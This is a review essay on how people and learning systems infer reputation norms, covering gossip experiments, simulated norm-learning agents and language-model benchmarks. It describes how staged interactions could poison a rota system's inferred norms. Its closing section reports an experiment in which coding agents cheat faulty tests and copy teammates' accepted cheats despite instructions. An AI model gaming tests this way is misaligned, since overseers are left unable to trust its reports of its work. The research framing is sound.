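In an experiment by Giardini and colleagues, students who contributed to shared pots could lie freely in messages about each other, but they had to begin each message with either "I know that" or "Someone told me that." Of the "I know that" messages, 21.8% were false, compared with 39.0% of the "Someone told me that" messages. In about 16% of the "I know that" messages, the sender had never played with the person they described. A vague source is therefore a warning sign, but a learner that relies on this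 sign will still believe many lies from people who claim to know.

In the competitive version, students who contributed more also sent a larger share of true messages. They had invested in a good reputation and needed reliable gossip for leaders to find them. The link was weak in the version without competition. This suggests that a learner should give more weight to what cooperative people say when they are competing to be chosen.

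#### Making lies costly

Számadó and colleagues name three things that could favor honesty: shared interests between speaker and listener, a penalty for sending false signals, and listeners who can check what they hear. Standard models of indirect reciprocity rule out all three, because in them false signals carry no penalty, populations are large and the same two people never meet twice. Checking also raises the problem of who checks the checkers. Honesty has a better chance in a restaurant with 20 employees, since they talk every day and will often find out who lied.

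Suppose Ann's rumor would gain her 1, and she would lose her good reputation if she were exposed as a liar. With 10% of verdicts wrong, that reputation is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the risk deters her if the chance of exposure is above 25%. However, under all four rules, colleagues judge only helping and refusing, so Ann would keep her good reputation even if she were exposed, unless her colleagues also started to judge what people say.

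Liars can also avoid exposure by choosing whom they talk to. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* points out that targets may retaliate when they learn what someone said about them, so people may confide mainly in listeners who won't repeat it. A penalty that applies only when a lie is exposed will miss much of this gossip. It also does nothing about false praise, which the target has no reason to report.

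The speaker's reputation offers some protection against manipulation. Samu and Takács found that negative messages hurt the target more when they came from someone the listener trusted, and had little effect when they came from someone with a bad reputation. But this also means that a liar with a good reputation does more damage.

#### Limiting how much praise people can give

If people have a limited amount of praise to give, false praise leaves them with less to give others. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, tested this with 160 people who played Prisoner's Dilemma games in groups of 20. In half of the sessions, players could give each of the other 19 up to 100 points. In the other half, they had 950 points to share out, so giving 100 to a friend left 850 for the other 18. The researchers also varied whether a player's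 average score changed their earnings.

Cooperation rose significantly only when points were both scarce and worth money. It went from 21.1% before players could gossip and give points to 32.9% in the first round when they could, but the increase didn't last. In the same sessions, players with high scores attracted more negative gossip than high scorers in other sessions. Limiting praise therefore means people have to give something up to flatter a friend, but it also gives them another reason to slander people with high scores.

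A learner that saw the act can sometimes catch a false verdict on its own. Under image scoring, it only needs to know whether Ann helped. That is also enough to catch disapproval of help under simple standing and approval of a refusal under shunning. Under stern judging, it always needs to know what the observer thinks of Bob, which the observer can also lie about. In every case, the learner must already know which rule people use, and it can't tell a single lie from an honest mistake.

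### Interactions staged for the learner

Suppose Bob does keep skipping shifts and wants the rota system to infer that people condemn anyone who refuses to cover for him. Instead of trying to change his colleagues' minds, he could more easily ask one friend to refuse him where the system can detect it, and another to tell the first friend off.

Suppose the system has watched 1,000 honest interactions among stern judges. If 2% of recipients have bad reputations, only 20 of those interactions are relevant to Bob's plan. If 5% of donors help everyone and the rest are discriminators, the donor refuses to help in 19 of the 20 and helps in one.

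Suppose also that 20% of verdicts are wrong, so observers approve of 15 of the refusals and condemn four. Each verdict is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the 11 more approvals than condemnations give odds of 4¹¹, or about 4 million to 1, that people approve of refusing someone like Bob. Twelve staged rebukes turn this into odds of 4 to 1 against, and 15 make it 256 to 1 against. The other 980 interactions don't offset the rebukes, because all four rules agree about good recipients. More accurate observers help only a little. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, Bob needs 18 rebukes instead of 12.

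Faking verdicts on helping a bad recipient takes even less effort, since the system has seen only one honest case. Two staged cases in which a friend covers for Bob and another friend praises it can outweigh that case, and the system will infer simple standing when the real rule is stern judging. The same method works against any of the four rules. Fake approval makes shunning look like image scoring, while fake disapproval makes image scoring look like shunning and simple standing look like stern judging.

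Cross-checking doesn't solve this problem. The refusals happened, the friend objected, and anyone who was there will confirm it. A penalty for false reports doesn't apply either, because nobody has reported anything false.

The system might detect manipulation from an unusually high number of recipients with bad reputations. If the normal rate is known to be 2%, about 20 such cases are expected in 1,000 interactions, and 32 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the attack that needs the least staging is the hardest to detect, because its two staged cases of help only raise the count from one to three. When one case is expected, three or more occur by chance about 8% of the time.

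Staging verdicts is harder if the system gives each observer one vote instead of counting every verdict. Suppose the 19 honest verdicts on refusals came from ten colleagues, eight of whom usually approved. Bob would then need seven colleagues to pretend to disapprove, instead of one friend doing so 12 times. This protects verdicts on helping a bad recipient less well, because the system has heard from only one honest observer, whom Bob can outvote with two friends.

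The system could also use records from before anyone knew it was learning from them. Bob can't stage those, although they may be out of date. The system should count the relevant cases it has seen for each question. If it reports "1,000 observations" but has seen only one case of help to a bad recipient, its users can't tell how easily two people could change its conclusion about such help.

### How exposed each rule is

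The table compares the four rules. It omits secretly refusing to help a good recipient, because in an honest group this benefits the donor under the same condition for all four rules. The results for lying observers come from the baseline simulations by Számadó and colleagues.

| Assessment rule | Cheapest way for a donor to earn approval in view | Effect of ruining the recipient's reputation | Runs that survived lying observers, out of 1,700 | What two staged cases can make it look like |
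|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Do anyone a small favor | None on verdicts | 2 (with punishment) | Shunning |
| Simple standing | Refuse a bad recipient | Refusing earns approval; a failed rumor does the donor no harm | 96 | Stern judging |
| Stern judging | Refuse a bad recipient | Refusing earns approval; a failed rumor backfires; people who help the victim lose approval | 0 | Simple standing |
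| Shunning | Do a good recipient a small favor | Refusing earns no approval; people who help the victim lose approval | 89 (with punishment) | Image scoring |

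## Which assessment rules people use

Ann's rumor about Bob helps her only if her colleagues excuse someone who refuses to help a shirker. Finding out which rules people follow requires experiments with people, because models can only show what happens in a group that follows a given rule.

In some of these experiments, people play games for money, and researchers infer a rule from whom they help. If Carla has to decide whether to give money to Ann, who earlier refused Bob, researchers treat her choice as a judgment of Ann. In others, people read about a donor and rate them, without affecting anyone's earnings. Both kinds of experiment test whether Carla's view of Ann depends on how Bob had treated others, which researchers call second-order information. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments and finds some evidence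 that people use this information and some that they don't.

### Whom people help

The best-known evidence against simple standing comes from Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*. They had 23 groups of seven people play a donation game and secretly told one person in each group to refuse everybody. Under that rule, nobody would blame the players who refused this person. But other players later refused those players almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts.

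The players seemed to expect their refusals to count against them. Those who refused to help the planted player were more generous to everyone else, and Milinski (2016) points out in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that this would make no sense if they expected others to excuse them.

The researchers gave second-order information to 12 of the groups and only first-order information to the other 11, and found no obvious difference. Milinski suggests this is because all the players had watched every interaction anyway. The comparison therefore tests whether a reminder helps, but not what people do when they would otherwise know nothing about Bob.

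Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied what people knew about their partners. In their experiment, 192 students at Penn State University played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Giving cost a student either $0.25 or $0.75, and the partner gained $1.25. Some students knew nothing about their partner, some saw the partner's last decision, and some also saw the previous decision of the person the partner had helped or refused.

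When it cost students $0.75 to give, they gave most in the two sessions with second-order information and least in the two with no information. The six sessions would fall into the predicted order by chance about 1% of the time. When it cost $0.25, students again gave most in the sessions with second-order information, but the order of the other sessions was unclear.

The information made students more generous, but the samples are too small to show that they used it to excuse justified refusals. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) used the original data to calculate how often students gave to each kind of partner. At the higher cost, students gave 31% of the time to partners who had refused a refuser and 26% of the time to partners who had refused a giver. These figures are based on 71 and 35 decisions, so the standard error of the difference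 is about 9 points, nearly twice the difference. At the lower cost, students gave five times out of seven and five times out of ten, respectively.

Gaudeul and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 168 people in Göttingen, Germany. Giving cost 5 or 10 units and was worth 25 to the partner. In the eleventh round, the researchers asked each person what they would do with every possible kind of partner, so they learned each person's whole pattern of behavior, not just the cases that came up. The table combines the two costs and treats a person's last act as their reputation.

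| Whom the person would help | Assessment rule it matches | People, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | 48 |
| Anyone who helped | Image scoring | 46 |
| Everyone except those who refused a refuser | The reverse of simple standing | 19 |
| Nobody | None | 18 |
| Everyone except those who refused a helper | Simple standing | 16 |
| Only those who helped a helper | Shunning | 10 |
| Those who helped a helper or refused a refuser | Stern judging | 1 |
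| Other patterns | None | 10 |

Only one person in 168 behaved as stern judging requires, although that rule does best in much of the theory. Image scoring, which theorists consider unstable, was nearly three times as common as simple standing.

The 19 people who reversed simple standing are harder to understand. They would forgive Ann for refusing someone helpful but not for refusing someone selfish. Some probably made a mistake, since only nine of the 15 who chose this pattern in the fifth round chose it again in the eleventh, compared with 12 of 16 for simple standing. But Gaudeul and colleagues' model predicts that the pattern can persist alongside simple standing, image scoring and helping everyone, and 129 of the 168 people chose one of these four. In the model, no pattern can sustain cooperation alone, and every stable cooperative mixture includes people who use second-order information.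 The model also predicts more people with the reversed pattern when helping costs more, but the experiment had six when it cost more and 13 when it cost less.

These 19 people and the 16 who followed simple standing largely cancel each other out in the averages: 43% of participants would help someone who had refused a helper, and 40% would help someone who had refused a refuser. A learner that saw only these averages would conclude that nobody cares whom Ann refused, although 40 of the 168 people treated the two cases differently.

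#### Who asks for the context

Researchers can also see when Carla wants second-order information if she has to ask for it. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) had 160 people in the Netherlands play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also ask about one of those decisions to see the last three decisions of the person the recipient had helped or refused. Asking was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

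Donors asked for context roughly a third of the time, mostly about refusals. Refusals accounted for 62.5% of requests when asking was free and 87.5% when it wasn't, although they made up only about 40% and 49% of interactions in those groups. Donors asked most often when the recipient had a mixed record, which suggests that they used the context to settle doubtful cases.

Donors responded more strongly to learning whom a recipient had refused than to learning whom the recipient had helped. Swakman and colleagues' estimates imply that, among donors who asked about a refusal, the odds of helping were about 16 times as high if the recipient had refused someone who never helped as if the recipient had refused someone who always did. Among donors who asked about an act of help, the odds were only about 2.8 times as high if the recipient had helped someone who always helped rather than someone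 who never did. Both estimates come from donors who had chosen to ask, so they probably overstate how much the average person cares about whom a recipient refused or helped.

Swakman and colleagues could identify a strategy for 131 of the 160 people. The most common strategy was to look only at the recipient's own decisions. People who used it helped 4% of recipients who had refused three times in a row and 81% of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority also considered the context of the recipient's decisions. All but one of them did so when judging refusals, and the other rewarded recipients for helping cooperative people, as stern judging would. So this experiment supports simple standing much more than stern judging, but even simple standing describes only some of the players.

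Two other games also suggest that people give priority to first-order information. In *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009), donors could help, do nothing or pay to harm the recipient, and they could buy second-order information for a small amount. According to Tateishi and Imada, about twice as many selective helpers relied only on the recipient's own behavior as used both kinds of information. In Göttingen, where this information was free and on the screen, 46 people matched image scoring and 46 matched one of the four second-order patterns in the table. Tateishi and Imada also describe a 2018 experiment by Okada and colleagues in which most people passed on both kinds of information about others, but participants helped those who had helped, regardless of whom they had helped.

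### How people rate what others do

In 2020, Yamamoto and colleagues ran three experiments in Japan, each with a different group of 200 participants. One used the restaurant scene. In another, a neighbor asks for personal advice. In the third, the recipient is an anonymous player who has donated in all or none of the last five rounds. Participants rated the donor on three questions, for a total score between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table shows the median scores.

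| What the donor did | Restaurant | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median score for justified refusal was exactly the midpoint in all three experiments, and the scores formed a single cluster around it. In the restaurant experiment, the middle half of the scores lay between 9 and 11. Most people therefore seem to have had no strong opinion of the donor. The median could also have been at the midpoint if half the participants had followed image scoring and condemned the donor while the other half followed simple standing and approved, but then the scores would have formed two clusters, one at each end.

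Participants rated donors who helped a bad recipient almost as highly as those who helped a good one. This result doesn't fit stern judging or shunning, because both rules rate helping a bad recipient as bad.

Yamamoto and colleagues could not tell whether people who gave a neutral rating were unsure or were declining to judge. The difference matters to a learner because someone who is unsure may form an opinion after hearing more about Bob.

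#### A rule with three levels

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) later added the donor's own reputation to the restaurant scene in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They collected 1,850 responses in Japan, with each participant reading one of 18 versions. The donor and the recipient could each have a good reputation, a bad one or none, and the donor either helped or refused. The researchers sorted the ratings into good, neutral and bad clusters.

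| Donor's earlier reputation | After helping anyone | After refusing a bad recipient | After refusing anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Neutral |
| Neutral | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Under the rule Yamamoto and colleagues call "gradating," helping raises a donor's reputation by one level. Refusing lowers it by one level, unless the recipient is bad, in which case it stays the same.

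The rule is closer to theory than the neutral ratings suggest. For justified refusals, the leading eight require only that a good donor stay good, and this rule meets that requirement. Ann's colleagues don't have to praise her for refusing to help Bob, as long as they don't think less of her.

*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) had proposed the staying rule, under which observers withhold judgment whether someone helps or refuses to help a bad recipient. The Japanese participants, however, gave people credit for helping bad recipients.

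Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether cooperation could last under the three-level rule when the benefit of help was three times its cost. When 2% of attempts to help failed and 2% of people were newcomers who acted at random, the group ended up refusing only people with bad reputations, and nearly everyone helped. With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, the group got stuck helping only people with neutral reputations, and help was given in about a third of interactions. The model leaves out wrong verdicts, so it probably makes cooperation look easier than it is.

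Under this rule, a neutral verdict could mean that a popular colleague refused someone who deserved help, that a newcomer refused a shirker, or that a shirker covered a shift. The learner can tell these apart only if it knows the donor's earlier reputation. But if someone refuses to help and is then judged good, the learner can infer that the donor was already good and the recipient was bad.

The rule also makes slander most useful to people whom others already like. If Ann is already popular and everyone believes her rumor, she can refuse to help Bob and stay popular. If she is new and has no reputation, refusing leaves her without one, whereas helping him would have earned her a good one.

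But part of the pattern may come from how the study measured opinions. Participants read that their colleagues, "including you," liked or disliked the donor, and then rated whether she was reliable, likable and approachable. These questions concern the person more than the act. Someone who held on to the opinion they had just read would also appear to change their mind gradually.

#### Ratings within and between groups

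Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors in a giving game from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). They first divided participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors, who belonged to either group and had helped or refused a recipient from either group. The recipient had donated in either all or none of the previous five rounds.

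Participants rated refusers about 16 points higher when the recipient was bad, though still around the middle of the scale. They rated helpers about 4 points lower when the recipient was bad. So people used second-order information in both cases, but it affected their view of refusals about four times as much.

The researchers expected people to pay more attention to the recipient's record within their own group, where reputations should matter most to them. For helpers, the recipient's record did make about 6 points more difference when donor and recipient were both in the participant's own group than when both were in the other group. For refusers, group membership made no clear difference. A close-knit workplace may therefore be somewhat harder on people who help shirkers than the averages suggest, though these groups were based on preferring the same painter, which is a much weaker bond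 than working the same shifts.

Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they themselves would donate to each donor. Participants rated donors higher for refusing a bad recipient than for refusing a good one. But the odds that they would donate were about three times as high if the donor had refused a good recipient, which no common assessment rule predicts.

The researchers have no clear explanation. They suggest that a recipient who had donated five times out of five may have seemed too generous, since other research has found that people in Japan like extreme altruists less than moderate ones. Participants might therefore have been more forgiving of someone who refused to help such a person. But their odds of donating to someone who had helped were also about 13 times as high when that person had helped a good recipient rather than a bad one. A good recipient thus made participants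 more willing to donate to the donor, whether the donor had helped or refused. This could happen if some participants were thinking of the generous recipient when they answered, though the study can't show whether they were. No money was at stake in this question, so the result needs to be repeated with real payments before anyone relies on it.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Tateishi and Imada describe a 2008 study by Mashima and Takahashi in which participants considered it more generous to help a bad recipient than a good one, but less socially appropriate. Participants also rated justified refusal positively rather than neutrally. If Ann covers for Bob, a colleague could call her kind and still think she shouldn't have done it, so a learner needs to distinguish judgments of generosity from judgments of appropriateness.

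### Why the findings differ

Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing demands too much working memory. Milinski later added that people often lack the information it requires. To judge whether Ann was right to refuse Bob, Carla has to know whether Bob's own last refusal was justified, which depends on the person he refused, and so on. If she has seen nine out of ten interactions, she will have seen all three in a chain of three only 73% of the time. Under image scoring she only has to keep a tally, and missing one act makes little difference to a score of +15.

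If memory is the obstacle, people should use second-order information more when it is in front of them. The rating studies fit this prediction, since participants had only one short scene to think about at a time. Swakman and colleagues' game partly fits it, because many donors used the context once they could look it up. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because 46 people in Göttingen ignored the information even though it was on the screen.

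A second possibility is that players and bystanders judge differently. A player has to pay to reward someone, and may act on feelings that have nothing to do with that person. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, students gave 71.0% of the time if they had received a gift the last time they were a recipient, and 32.9% of the time if they had not. Whether the partner had given in their own last decision had a similar effect, raising giving from 37.4% to 71.1%. Players also have their own reputations to look after. Swakman and colleagues found a few players who helped mainly when their own record was poor. Their rate of helping fell from 60% to 15% after they had helped twice in a row.

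On this account, the same person should use second-order information more when rating Ann than when deciding whether to help her. Tateishi and Imada asked the same people to do both and found a difference, but the recipient's record affected both answers, sometimes in opposite directions. Having nothing to lose when rating can't explain that difference, because the donation question was also hypothetical and participants had nothing to lose there either.

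People may also use the recipient's record mainly as a clue to the donor's intentions. Helping usually looks well meant, whereas refusing could be selfish or principled. If so, people should ask for the context of refusals more than the context of help, as the donors in Swakman and colleagues' study did. This account could also explain the neutral ratings. In the 2025 version of the restaurant scene, the donor has plenty of time but declines to help, for no stated reason. She might be refusing because Bob never covers for anyone, or because she would rather spend the evening at home. If participants couldn't tell which, a rating near the middle would be reasonable, and it should rise if she gave the first reason.

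The donor's expression could provide a similar clue. Milinski describes research on a trust game, in which one player sends money and hopes the other will send some back. Players who had decided to send money back were likely to show a genuine smile, which is hard to fake, but only when a lot of money was at stake. Carla might judge Ann less harshly if Ann looked sorry to refuse. Colleagues in a restaurant can use both expressions and records, but players at separate computers have to rely on records alone, as would a system that reads only the rota.

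The results of games and ratings may also differ because the studies took place in different countries. All 3,054 people in the two studies by Yamamoto and colleagues and the one by Tateishi and Imada came from Japanese crowdsourcing sites. The games by Bolton, Swakman, Gaudeul and their colleagues took place in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany. These studies don't show whether Americans would also give neutral ratings, or whether Japanese players would also favor image scoring.

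Milinski reports that people in experiments gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, and that even justified punishment leaves a person's reputation unchanged. If people see refusing Bob as a mild punishment, their reluctance to praise it may not be specific to Japan. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a contrasting case, the historian Avner Greif's account of eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who agreed never to hire an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded for himself, others could cheat him without losing their good name. These traders depended for their living on an explicit rule that excused justified refusal.

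### What a learner should expect

A learner shouldn't start by treating the four common rules as equally likely. The evidence is strongest on helping a bad recipient, the rare case that separates simple standing from stern judging. In Göttingen, 81 people helped selectively and would help someone who had helped a refuser, while 13 would refuse such a person but help someone who had helped a helper. If these choices reflect how people judge, the learner should start with odds of about 6 to 1 that a given observer approves of helping a bad recipient.

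If 5% of verdicts are wrong, as in the earlier example, one approval then brings the odds that the observer really approves of such help to nearly 120 to 1, so the learner has to wait about 400 interactions instead of 800. If the observer disapproves, the odds that they really condemn such help are only about 3 to 1, so the learner should wait for more evidence before concluding that the observer is a stern judge.

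The learner should also expect colleagues to follow different rules. If a restaurant with 20 employees had the same mixture as Göttingen, about five or six would follow image scoring, two simple standing, two the reverse of simple standing, and one shunning. Six would help everyone and two would help nobody, so their choices would reveal little about how they judge. A learner that fits one rule to the whole staff will probably settle on image scoring and then mispredict the judgments of people who care whom Ann refused. Fitting a rule to each person avoids this but takes longer. If one randomly chosen colleague reacts to each interaction, the learner needs about 840 interactions to hear an average of two verdicts per person on refusing a bad recipient. If everyone follows the same rule, it needs only two verdicts in total, which takes about 42 interactions.

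People may say nothing about justified refusals. Suppose colleagues have 100 chances to comment on such refusals, and they approve six times, disapprove four times and say nothing 90 times. A learner that ignores silence and assumes 5% of verdicts are wrong would count two more approvals than disapprovals and put the odds that people approve at 19², or 361 to 1. It would base this confidence on ten remarks and miss that the other 90 reactions were neutral. To avoid this, it has to treat "no opinion" as a possible verdict alongside approval and disapproval.

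The learner also has to distinguish colleagues who have no opinion from those who rarely voice one. Carla might praise about half of the helpful acts she sees. If she also approved of justified refusals and praised them just as often, she would stay silent about seven in a row less than 1% of the time. But if she hardly ever praises anyone, the learner can infer almost nothing from seven silences and would have to ask her.

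## AI agents that learn norms from how others are sanctioned

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Classifier Norm Model, an early attempt to build an AI system that learns norms by watching whom others punish. Such a learner has to decide what an observer's silence means. In this model, anyone who could have punished an act and didn't counts, by definition, as approving of it.

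### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky and colleagues wanted groups of agents to develop shared norms without a central controller and without revealing their rewards to each other. The agents share only a log of sanctions, which all of them can read in full. In the simulated worlds, an agent shows disapproval by "zapping" another with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, the log records what the first agent could see and whether it zapped. In a restaurant, the equivalent would be a list of every time one colleague could have told another off, whether or not they did.

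Each agent uses the log to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single frame of what a potential punisher saw and estimates the probability ψ of a zap. Training reduces the average of

−[z log ψ + (1 − z) log(1 − ψ)]

where z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't. If a zap followed, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes matter most.

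The agents also have a built-in reward for punishing as the group does. An agent receives a bonus if it zaps when its classifier puts the probability of a zap at 0.5 or more. It is penalized if it zaps when the probability is lower, and in the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus. Agents therefore learn to avoid behavior that others punish and to punish it themselves.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games. In the first, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best if everyone plants the same color. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colors, the other half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the second game, apples grow only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. In both games, an agent's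 own color shows what work it last did, and gray usually means it has been eating while others worked.

With the norm model, the most common berry took up more than half of the patches on average, and agents earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They also earned more in the pollution game. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from whom the agents zapped rather than from less punishment.

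However, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant more blue early on and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to predict this zapping, the bonus rewards more of it, and agents switch to blue to avoid punishment. Nothing in the design tests whether a norm is useful. High classifier accuracy isn't evidence of usefulness either, because accuracy rises partly when agents start to punish as their classifiers predict.

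The log also includes zaps made out of self-interest, such as when an agent zaps a rival to get to a berry first. The classifier counts these as disapproval of the rival's behavior. People discount a punishment when they suspect the punisher's motives, but the classifier has no way to do this.

Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design in the pollution game to see which ones mattered:

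- **Continued training.** In the main experiments, they stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly.
- **Private sanctions.** When agents learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves, they earned more than agents without the norm model but less than agents with the public log.
- **Equal bonus and penalty.** Earnings fell slightly when the two were the same size. Both were then smaller than the reward from an apple, so an agent could gain by zapping someone wrongly to take one.

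The first result may have occurred because the classifiers stopped labeling a behavior as condemned once punishment had eliminated it and the log contained no new examples. Vinitsky and colleagues also suggest that agents that had started to cooperate were still being zapped at random, which may have trained the classifiers to label cooperation as punishable.

### Inferring rules from behavior

The Classifier Norm Model can't learn a norm unless somebody punishes someone. People can sometimes learn norms without any punishment. A visitor who sees a row of shoes by the front door will probably take theirs off, even if nobody has ever scolded a guest for keeping them on. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposed that people make such inferences by assuming that everyone pursues their own desires within shared constraints. A model based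 on this idea predicted people's inferences well.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that learn norms by watching others in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Each learner starts with 68 possible norms and considers each one unlikely. Some are prohibitions, such as not picking apples in another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted to clean it within 20 steps. After watching what others do, the learner updates its belief in each norm by Bayes' rule. It estimates how likely those actions would be under a norm by working out what someone who wanted apples but obeyed the norm would do. If an agent takes a detour around a territory full of apples, a prohibition explains this better than self-interest does.

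In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. On average, it accepted 83% of these norms within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods can need millions. But it also accepted about nine norms that the others did not follow, so only 32% of the roughly 13 norms it accepted were correct.

Some of the false norms came from situations that agents never got into. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, no agent moved when it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner sometimes inferred that moving then was forbidden. It also judged each norm separately, so one pattern of behavior could lead it to infer several overlapping norms. The learner made the opposite mistake with an obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner to pay, and after 300 steps the learner's average confidence in this obligation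 was only 0.4.

A learner could make the first kind of mistake about Bob. Suppose it expects colleagues to refuse to help him 95% of the time if helping is allowed, and 99% of the time if it is forbidden. Suppose also that helping is allowed, but they always refuse because they would rather have the evening off. Each refusal multiplies the learner's odds that helping is forbidden by only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, but after about 110 refusals those odds have grown by a factor of 99.

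Oldenburg and Tan also replaced agents over time to see whether norms would survive. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations faded even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner could learn its duties only from the other cleaner. In another experiment, three learners started with no norms and came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believe in, so arbitrary norms can emerge without any punishment.

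### Language models as newcomers

Language models can use both behavior and sanctions as evidence of a norm. Li and colleagues tested how well models do this in NormGym, their simulated community with a hidden rule. NormGym has 50 rules, all arbitrary so that models can't rely on norms they already know. Access rules restrict where agents may go, such as which door they must leave by. Procedure rules restrict how or when they may move. Coordination rules set the shape of a queue, and allocation rules assign seats, doors or space.

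The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with six to ten agents in total, at least one of which breaks the rule. A red X appears on any agent that has just broken it. At each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the rule is and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then fix the newcomer's final belief and test the newcomer in new episodes, in the café and in a place with a different layout. In these tests, the shortest route to the newcomer's two goals breaks the rule, and the newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both without a violation. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it succeeded, in the café unless stated otherwise.

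| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules | All rules, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when Li and colleagues told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. Four smaller open-weight models succeeded at most 3.3% of the time in the café. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, may well do better than those in the table.

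The human score of 88% counts only the best performance on each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each, from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each rule. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 41% chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 88% of the time. The result shows that people can solve the task, but not that the average person would beat Claude Opus 5.

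The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the rule and receiving sanctions. Like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, they believed in too many rules. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were ones the community didn't have. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and off-limits areas.

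Li and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn rules better, using 33 rules for training and the other 17 for testing. The best result came from training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the rule, which raised its success rate from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 test episodes). Training it only to judge others left it at zero. Even the trained models hardly changed their beliefs after watching others, so the training didn't fix the weakness that matters most for a system that only observes.

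### When agents copy what others get away with

Language models can also give too much weight to a verdict on someone else. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on AI agents that solve programming problems, most of them with gpt-5.6-luna. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

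Agents in a team could open a file with their teammates' latest submissions. An automatic check labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

Disapproval had a weaker effect than the written rule would suggest. When Vaid changed only the label, agents copied a rejected cheat much less often than an accepted one, but most still copied the rejected one. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat and its label, 59 (34%) cheated.

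An accepted cheat could lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it, and the experiments support both explanations. Some agents saw no cheat, only a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 that had an empty file and no such sentence. The sentence gave them no code to copy, so they may have taken it as permission. In another experiment, agents that worked alone saw a working cheat without a label or an author. This raised the number of cheaters from four to 12 out of 60, which suggests that seeing a method also has some effect on its own.

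The agents in Vaid's experiments learned more readily from others than the models in NormGym did. One likely reason is that the file in Vaid's experiments contained code that agents could adapt, while a newcomer in NormGym has to work out which part of an agent's behavior led to the red X. Learning from others was also easier for Vaid's agents because it helped them pass the check. Neither study gives much reason to expect a model to learn what a group condemns just from seeing others punished.

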